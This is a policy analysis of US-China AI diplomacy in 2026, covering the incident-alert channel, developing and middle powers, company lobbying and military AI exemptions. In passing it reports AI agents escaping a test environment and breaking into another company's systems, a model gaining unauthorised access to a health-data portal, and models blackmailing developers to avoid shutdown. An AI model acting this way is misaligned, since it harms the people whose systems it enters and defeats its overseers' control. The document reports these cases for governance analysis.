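Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI, "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, though prosecutors normally act only after the harm is done.

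In early November Trump sounded more flexible. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also describes him as opposing global rules that could constrain the technology.

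These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump seems willing to accept some limits if the United States chooses them and keeps its lead. But he would want to know that China was accepting similar limits, and the most obvious way to find out is a binding agreement with inspections.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, made the fullest American case for cooperation in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to guard against shared risks, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command". But he also warned against illusions about their differences, and none of his proposals would stop either country from building a particular system.

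Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

American conduct fits this position fairly well. The government has been willing to restrict AI on its own, as in June, when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but its August framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. It also continued to restrict China's chip supply during the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Five days after the meeting, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies to its export blacklist.

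### What Beijing says and does

Xi talks about AI risk more readily than Trump does. Standing beside Trump in September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen, where he called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

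An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is better evidence of real concern than a summit speech, because the journal's main readers are party officials, not foreign diplomats. But it does not bind the government, and "human control" is no more precise than the "human approval" in the Beijing statement.

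China has instead most consistently asked for looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's top aims for the September visit. Beijing argues that the controls deny technology to other countries in the name of security, and some of its partners agree. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

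It is unclear from China's conduct how much it would give up for safety. It has complained about American chip controls but told its companies not to buy one of the Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed. It has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models, yet its developers still release powerful ones for anyone to download. Neither Beijing's official list of results from the September visit nor Xinhua's account of the November meeting mentions a limit that China would place on its own developers.

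The request for chips also makes a safety agreement harder to negotiate. More chips would let Chinese developers test their models more thoroughly, but would help them race. American officials can easily see the request as an attempt to catch up, while Chinese officials can see a refusal as proof that Washington wants to win. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter controls whatever the outcome.

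### How the SI Dialogue began

Biden administration officials met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the reportedly planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

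On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate without the obligations of a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not open to negotiation.

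Excluding chips from the talks from the start probably made an agreement on incidents easier, since neither side had to reopen its most bitter technology dispute. But it also removed the concession that China wanted most. This ruled out a deal close to conditional market access, in which the United States would offer more chips in return for verified limits on how China used them.

Both governments published the result after Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which are nearly identical and only three sentences each. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

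| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limits on developers or governments | None | None |

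The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is probably harmless because Trump uses the new term to mean AI in general, but it would matter if American officials later decided that the channel covered only the most capable systems.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. This is a reasonable defence of a modest agreement, because officials who already know each other will find it easier to deal with an emergency and perhaps to negotiate limits later.

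### What the incident channel still has to settle

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Bessent gave one detail in his November speech, saying that each country would alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

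In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Had the channel existed then, Washington would have been responsible for any warning under Bessent's description, because the models were American. But officials would first have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to warrant one. As a break-in at one company, it might not have met a threshold based on damage to national security, but it would have met one based on an agent escaping from its test environment.

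They would also have needed a deadline for companies to report incidents, because a company usually knows about one before its government does. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If Washington waited 15 days for a company's report, its warning could reach Beijing long after an escaped agent had entered Chinese networks.

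The sender would also have to decide how much detail to include in the message. A detailed account of how the agents broke in would help Chinese companies defend themselves, but it could also show Chinese intelligence how to use the same method. A vague account would reduce that risk but help the companies less.

If a criminal in a third country used an open-weight Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of it only from Washington. The texts do not establish whether this would count as an incident involving a Chinese model, or what China would have to do about it.

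*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed much of this unfinished work. The two sides still had to agree on what makes a risk "major", which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, and which incidents to report. They also had to settle how quickly to report incidents, what information to include, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The commentary also argued that officials cannot learn how the risks are changing unless they collect cases.

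By that last argument, the channel could also be useful outside emergencies. If the two governments saw the same incidents, their estimates of the risk might become more similar. In the model, one government's low estimate is enough to keep both racing, so a shared record of incidents could eventually make limits easier to agree on. But the record would have to include near misses, which governments would be most tempted to hide.

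A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither text on the AI channel requires the receiving side to reply.

### What came of the November round?

It is unclear whether the November round took place as planned or what it produced. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month.

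Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter between two presidents who still disagreed about chips and export controls. Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the SI Dialogue. Xinhua's account records Xi's appeal for human control and Trump's call for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

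BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the evidence for this is weak. Xinhua does not report such an agreement, although China had good reason to publicise one, and Trump spoke against robust regulation on the same day. If the leaders did use the phrase, they have not explained what the guardrails are. BigGo also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

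Abiri points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods could lead toward such requirements. But two governments can use the same test and still disagree about whether a model that fails it may be sold. A duty to test would go further than an exchange of methods, and a duty to withhold a model that failed would begin to resemble a red line.

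Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December, when they could at least announce how the channel will work. Trade will compete for their attention, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and farm sales are easier to agree on than AI.

### Could an agreement work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a lack of trust between the United States and China is not enough to explain why they have no binding limits on AI, because a pact can work without trust. Money-laundering control offers some support for her view, since both countries belong to the Financial Action Task Force and have let foreign assessors examine their financial controls.

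The model of the race shows how checks could replace trust. Suppose the risk is at the lower level, where racing was always better, and both governments sign a limit. Each has a probability *d* of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A government that cheats gets 4 if it is not caught and 0.4 if it is, because both sides then race. Cheating is therefore worth 4 − 3.6*d* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3 as long as the other side keeps it. Keeping the agreement is better once *d* is above about 28%.

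Each government would still worry that its rival meant to cheat from the start, but good checks reduce that worry too, because a government that discovers the cheating early loses less:

| Chance of catching a cheat early | Confidence in the other side needed |
|---|---|
| No checks | Racing is always better |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 6% |

With a 90% chance of early detection, a government could sign even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. Wagman's argument is therefore sound in principle. Distrust makes an agreement depend on inspection but does not rule it out. The United States and the Soviet Union showed this in 1987, when they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites.

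Deterring cheating is harder for AI for two reasons. First, catching a cheat is useful only if the other country can still respond. If a country that cheated undetected could win a decisive lead worth 10, inspectors would need about a 70% chance of catching it early, instead of 28%, to make compliance the better choice. Second, nobody can currently promise either figure for a secret training run, because reliable checks on what data centres compute may be years away. Distrust also slows work on those checks, because each country would have to let the other's engineers into its data centres to test them.

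Another test is the unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have held between former officials and scholars since 2019. The talks have continued through a trade war, a pandemic and the balloon dispute, and participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because the two governments have just set up a channel for "incidents" without defining the word. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that, after the September summit, experts at a Brookings event discussed how to make the official dialogue practical.

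These talks are good evidence that Americans and Chinese can work together on sensitive subjects without first settling their countries' disputes, but weaker evidence that their governments would accept limits. People who join such meetings already tend to favour cooperation, and they do not have to shut down a project or explain a lost lead to voters or generals. After seven years of meetings, the two governments have an official dialogue and a promise to warn each other, but no limit on what their developers may build.

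Governments that distrust each other can make promises when both benefit from keeping them. Biden and Xi did so in 2024 when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. A limit on frontier AI is harder to agree on because each side may expect to gain by breaking it.

Better inspection could reduce that temptation, but would not address Trump's objection to robust regulation. His administration opposes global governance of AI in principle, so it might refuse a limit even if inspectors could check every Chinese data centre. Washington would also have to believe that the danger justified giving up some of its freedom to act.

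## Why have other states and companies not supplied the pressure?

Most governments have little influence over frontier AI, and those that have some would risk losing investment, chips or models by using it. Governments also disagree about which limits matter most. Some AI company chief executives ask for international rules, while others oppose them. By early December 2026, no group of states or companies had made its business with the United States or China conditional on a red line.

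### Human rights or catastrophe?

The scientists in Beijing proposed red lines on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while many human rights groups would start with surveillance and discrimination, which already harm people.

In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to unite "around agreed red lines" and called for independent verification (Türk, 2026). He said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, and Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that more than one developer had published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers. Türk also discussed AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the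 environment, but he did not specify where the red lines should be.

Few governments could apply this pressure. Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developers to restrain and no chips to withhold. Outside the United States and China, the chip supply chain depends heavily on Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

Civil-society groups set out their own approach at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the UN Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises the meeting, which 180 people attended, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments. In a session on red lines, participants wanted to derive the limits from international human rights law and to ban or suspend any use of AI that is fundamentally incompatible with it. They thought scale could make a use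 of AI unacceptable, and gave mass surveillance as an example. They also urged policymakers to act on harms that human rights groups had already documented "rather than waiting for scientific consensus".

The two groups rely on different kinds of evidence. Rights groups can point to people a system has wronged. Scientists worried about self-replication have to argue from test results and a few incidents that something much worse could follow. Governments that demand proof of harm will find the rights case easier to accept, while those that fear an irreversible disaster will not want to wait for proof.

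The lists would also restrict different groups. A ban on self-replicating AI would mainly restrict developers, while a ban on mass surveillance would restrict governments, including many whose votes a global agreement would need. Türk named Myanmar and Serbia among the countries where digital surveillance is becoming a stronger tool of repression, and both are founding members of WAICO, China's AI organisation.

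Chinese regulators have a third set of priorities. People close to them told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. In July, Graylin therefore expected proposals about loss of control to fail in Beijing, and thought that cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons had a better chance. The *Qiushi* essay in November, which warned of AI escaping human control, suggests that Beijing's view may be changing.

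Combining the lists could reduce support. Suppose 70 of 100 governments would accept limits on dangerous systems and 60 would accept limits on surveillance. A treaty with both could have between 30 and 60 supporters, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. Bargaining could raise that number, since a government might accept a limit it dislikes to get one it wants.

Campaigners are less divided than their lists suggest. In another session at the Geneva meeting, participants asked for both red lines and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. Few people who worry about surveillance object to a ban on self-replicating AI. Campaigners disagree mostly about what governments should do first, which would be much easier to settle than the objections of governments that want to keep their surveillance systems.

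### The fear of being shut out

For many developing countries, the more immediate danger is not getting advanced AI at all. Governments put help with computing power, data and skills first in their submissions to the UN, and António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for it. More than 20 countries have nominated training centres for a related UN network, according to Graylin.

Pakistan has expressed the fear of exclusion most directly. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the Security Council the warning about "denial of technology". Pakistan had made this complaint before. Arab News' *Pakistan calls for removal of technology restrictions to aid developing nations* quotes a Pakistani diplomat who told a Council meeting in 2025 that the Global South would fall further behind unless states removed "all undue restrictions".

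But Pakistan supports some limits on AI. Roytburg reports that Dar's top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over it. In November, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026), Pakistan asked the Security Council for guardrails and insisted that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its position is consistent if it wants to restrict how people use AI but not who may buy it.

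Pakistan has particular reason to distrust supply controls. It built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most nuclear suppliers other than China refuse to sell it reactors. Belfield's proposed chip agreement is modeled on that treaty. Supporters credit the treaty with slowing the spread of the bomb, but a Pakistani official may see it as a system that let five countries keep their weapons while restricting everyone else's technology.

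Conditional market access could deny technology to poor countries, mainly if their supplier failed the audit. The red lines themselves would barely affect most of these countries, because they have no developer that trains models above the proposed thresholds. They would need a working regulator, but under the plan by Trager and colleagues they could ask the international auditor to inspect companies for them. If China lost its certificate, however, Kenya would have to stop importing Chinese AI even if Kenya itself was certified, and Kenyan companies might have to pay for more expensive American models.

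Developing countries also have safety problems that the usual tests miss. Speakers at the July meeting in Geneva pointed out that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. An auditor that tested only in English could therefore pass a model that was unsafe in Hausa or Khmer. Countries with few experts will also find it harder to detect failures. These problems give developing countries a practical reason to call for a larger role in writing the rules, as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports they are doing.

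### What China and the United States offer

China has built an organisation, WAICO, around the demand for access. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more had joined by early August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 16 Asian members (counting Russia), 13 African, five Latin American and Caribbean, and three European. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. By November WAICO had 38 members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

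WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to build members' AI capacity, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI governance; none of these is a limit on AI. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO's agreement calls for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

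The concrete offer is still small. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa. That is about 26 places a year for each member if only members get them. China's free models are probably worth much more to these countries, but they can download those without becoming members.

Graylin thinks China wants to use WAICO to set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. He also thinks that in practice WAICO does much the same work as the proposed UN fund and could work with it. The analyst Kyle Chan, whom Capelouto quotes, doubts that China's AI diplomacy has much substance.

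Several WAICO members have not committed to either Chinese or American technology. In Tanzania, for example, the head of the technology commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon, a founding member, is testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Joining WAICO evidently does not oblige a country to choose Chinese technology, which helps explain why so many have joined.

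The United States responded to China's offer on 2 September, when G20 innovation ministers, under an American presidency, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that they agreed on pro-innovation policy, workforce training, intellectual property, standards and investment in AI supply chains. This is a different kind of offer from China's, because China itself joined the statement and only a minority of developing countries belong to the G20, though the newspaper presents it as a "better offer".

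A State Department spokesperson also told Capelouto that China's promises of partnership "give way to dependency" on its infrastructure and on poor technical standards. Dependence on the United States has risks too, as foreign customers learned in June when Washington cut off two Anthropic models. Neither power has asked developing countries to accept a red line in return for technology, so these countries have had no reason to bargain over one.

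### What middle powers would lose

A middle power with a large market or a useful industry has more influence than most countries but also more to lose. India, Britain, France and the Gulf states all want investment in AI, and most of the money and chips come from the United States.

India's stated aims are compatible with limits on AI. George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, told the Security Council that AI standards should, among other things, address risks, promote innovation and make the benefits available to everyone. India could put pressure on American developers because it has so many users, although many of them pay nothing. But Google and Microsoft announced $32.5 billion of investment in Indian AI and cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and closing the market would put such projects at risk.

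Britain has one of the strongest government teams for testing AI, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, and talks to both Washington and Beijing. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) therefore describes it as well placed to bring other middle powers together. But so far Britain has been careful not to fall out with Washington. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a planned AI law partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The United States still suspended a technology agreement with Britain that December, during a trade dispute.

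France has both drawn attention to the risks of advanced AI and promoted its own AI industry. It convened the Security Council's meeting on loss of control, but used its own AI summit to attract investment. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should leave the most general models to self-regulation. France had a national developer, Mistral, to protect. The final Act imposed binding duties anyway.

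The Gulf states have money and energy but need American permission to buy the best chips. The United Arab Emirates won that permission with security promises and diplomacy. In 2026 Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline carried alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If access to chips depends on loyalty, a public campaign to restrain American developers would put that access at risk. The Gulf states also keep some links with China. Oman is a founding member of WAICO, and Capelouto names Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, among the institutions that seem fairly comfortable with Chinese AI.

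Middle powers could spread the risk by acting together, but each would prefer the others to go first. Suppose there are ten of them, and the United States and China will accept a limit only if at least seven threaten to close their markets. Making the threat costs a country 3 in lost investment, and the limit is worth 5 to all ten, including those that did nothing. What a country should do depends on how many others it expects to act:

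| Others expected to act | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | −3 | 0 |
| Exactly six | 2 | 0 |
| Seven or more | 2 | 5 |

A country expects to gain by joining only if it thinks its membership will decide the outcome. If American retaliation raised the loss from joining above 5, the country would not join even then.

Australia shows that a middle power may still act when the rules protect its own people. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security throughout development and report incidents quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

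Australia acted because an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health system. The government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which include considering compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour and criminal penalties for the worst violations. Australia will benefit from these rules even if nobody copies them, so it did not have to wait for six other countries.

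Australia's plan sets conditions on companies and would not penalise a country for weak regulation. None of the duties that Xinhua lists bans a particular AI capability. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the government has not set a date for the legislation. The government is getting tougher with AI companies but still wants them to stay, and it expects the duties to attract investment by building trust.

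### What companies ask for

At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked governments for shared rules. Amodei wanted to start with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the greater danger is a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg also names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the technology leaders who do not share Amodei's and Altman's view.

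Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and Roytburg notes that the testing and verification rules these two companies propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Hugging Face hosts open models, which strict rules might keep off its site. Governments therefore have a reason to check the companies' arguments against other evidence, although self-interest doesn't make any of the arguments wrong.

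The worry that rules would favor large incumbents has some basis. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 1% of it, while one with $20 million spends half. Participants at another of the July sessions in Geneva said that start-ups often depend on big technology companies for models and computing power, and struggle to pay for human rights checks. A high compute threshold would spare most small companies, but only until governments lowered it as training became more efficient.

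Most documented lobbying is about national and European laws, since governments have not produced a draft treaty for companies to support or oppose. The record is mixed, sometimes within one company:

- In 2022 OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, as *Time* magazine reported the following year. By then Altman was publicly calling for global regulation.
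- In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.
- In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's later law, SB 53.
- Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules and raised about $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

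According to Graylin, Chinese companies have instead been asking to be taken off American lists of restricted or risky companies. He reports that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this and that it was the request he heard most often in Shanghai. Chinese developers generally treat safety as following government rules, which they already find burdensome. They also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they would lose a lot if foreign markets closed.

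### Choosing the forum that asks least

A government that wants to appear active on AI can join several governance forums without accepting any bans. According to Chatham House, the UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary.

| Forum | What a country gains | What it must accept |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | A hearing | No limits |
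| WAICO | Training and technical partners | No red line among its priorities |
| G20 innovation statement | Support for growth and investment | No limit among its main subjects |
| Pax Silica | More secure supplies of chips and minerals | No safety standard |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared protection of human rights | A duty to consider bans |

Brazil and Indonesia belong to both WAICO and the G20, so they can take what each offers. The leading powers also choose among forums. China launched WAICO outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), while also calling for global governance at the UN. The United States rejected international controls at the Security Council in September, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), three weeks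 after leading the G20 to a statement about growth.

Consensus rules make weak results more likely. A G20 statement needs every member's agreement, so one objector can get a proposed limit removed from the text, while hardly anyone objects to passages on skills or investment. If a few governments insist on stronger wording, the others can issue the weaker text elsewhere.

Having many forums has advantages. The Geneva Dialogue produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing groups without creating a global regulator. Chatham House argues that small coalitions could then move ahead on subjects such as deepfakes without waiting for everyone. Costa Rica suggested agreeing by 2027 on a bare minimum, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. This would help countries compare their rules, but Chatham House accepts that it cannot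 bind the United States or China.

A majority of states could try to act without the two leaders. About 130 UN members belong to neither WAICO nor Pax Silica, and they could pass a General Assembly resolution in favour of red lines if they agreed on them. The resolution would not be legally binding, so they might write a treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

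## Why are military systems left out, and what does that cost?

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, the two most important sets of binding AI rules, both leave out military AI because few governments would let a civilian regulator or a foreign court limit their defence work. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding limit. The exemption barely weakens some red lines, such as a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, but it could exclude the most dangerous projects from a red line on self-improvement.

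### How the exemptions work

*Article 2* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the lawmakers thought international law was the better place for rules on AI in war. The second reason would be stronger if international law had any binding rules written for AI in war.

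The boundary of the exemption is also unclear. The Act covers police use of a face-recognition system to look for burglars, but not an intelligence agency's use of the same system to look for terrorists. Verfassungsblog, a legal website, points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that a future court ruling might narrow the exemption. In a 2020 case on phone and internet records, the EU's highest court held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

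The Council of Europe's convention (2024) goes further and leaves out national defence altogether. Nor does any party have to apply it to activities that protect its national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) notes that national security work must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. But states already had those human rights duties, so this condition adds little. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

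Conditional market access would have even less effect on military AI, because an army that builds a system for itself has no foreign customers to lose. Other countries could punish its government by shutting out its civilian AI companies, but they would first have to find out about a secret project. A chip embargo would have more effect, because military models need the same chips as civilian ones, but a government short of chips would probably supply its armed forces first.

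### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September, according to their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text defines the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and covers human control, risk reduction and accountability. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and deletions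 at the last minute.

The treaty's members met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported or were open to such talks. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story, names Israel as another opponent.

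The members compromised by giving the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which only allowed the experts to formulate elements of an instrument. But António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. ThePrint reported in March that In den Bosch already expected states to miss that deadline.

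Meanwhile, armies have started using the technology, though accounts conflict on how widely. Johnson, writing for UN News, describes killer robots as "already the norm" on the battlefield. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) cites activists who said that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in some instances. The activists' account is more convincing because they are campaigning for a ban and have no reason to play down the problem.

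Supporters of a treaty do better in the UN General Assembly, where nobody has a veto:

- In 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution asking Guterres to collect views on autonomous weapons. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as the four opponents. China and Israel abstained.
- In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).
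- In 2025, 156 states voted in favour in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States joined Russia in voting against.
- In 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, as the campaign's own headline puts it in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These numbers overstate support for a ban, because a state that votes for consultations or a report gives up no weapons. Some supporters of a treaty also don't want the General Assembly to write it. South Africa asked for negotiations but warned against moving them out of the Geneva forum, where the main military powers take part.

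Governments also hold separate summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, but these produce only voluntary texts, and even those have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the blueprint from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined.

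### What counts as meaningful human control?

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. The officer has chosen the area, the period and the type of target, but the drone selects which tank to hit and when. An ambulance might stop beside the tank after the officer's last decision.

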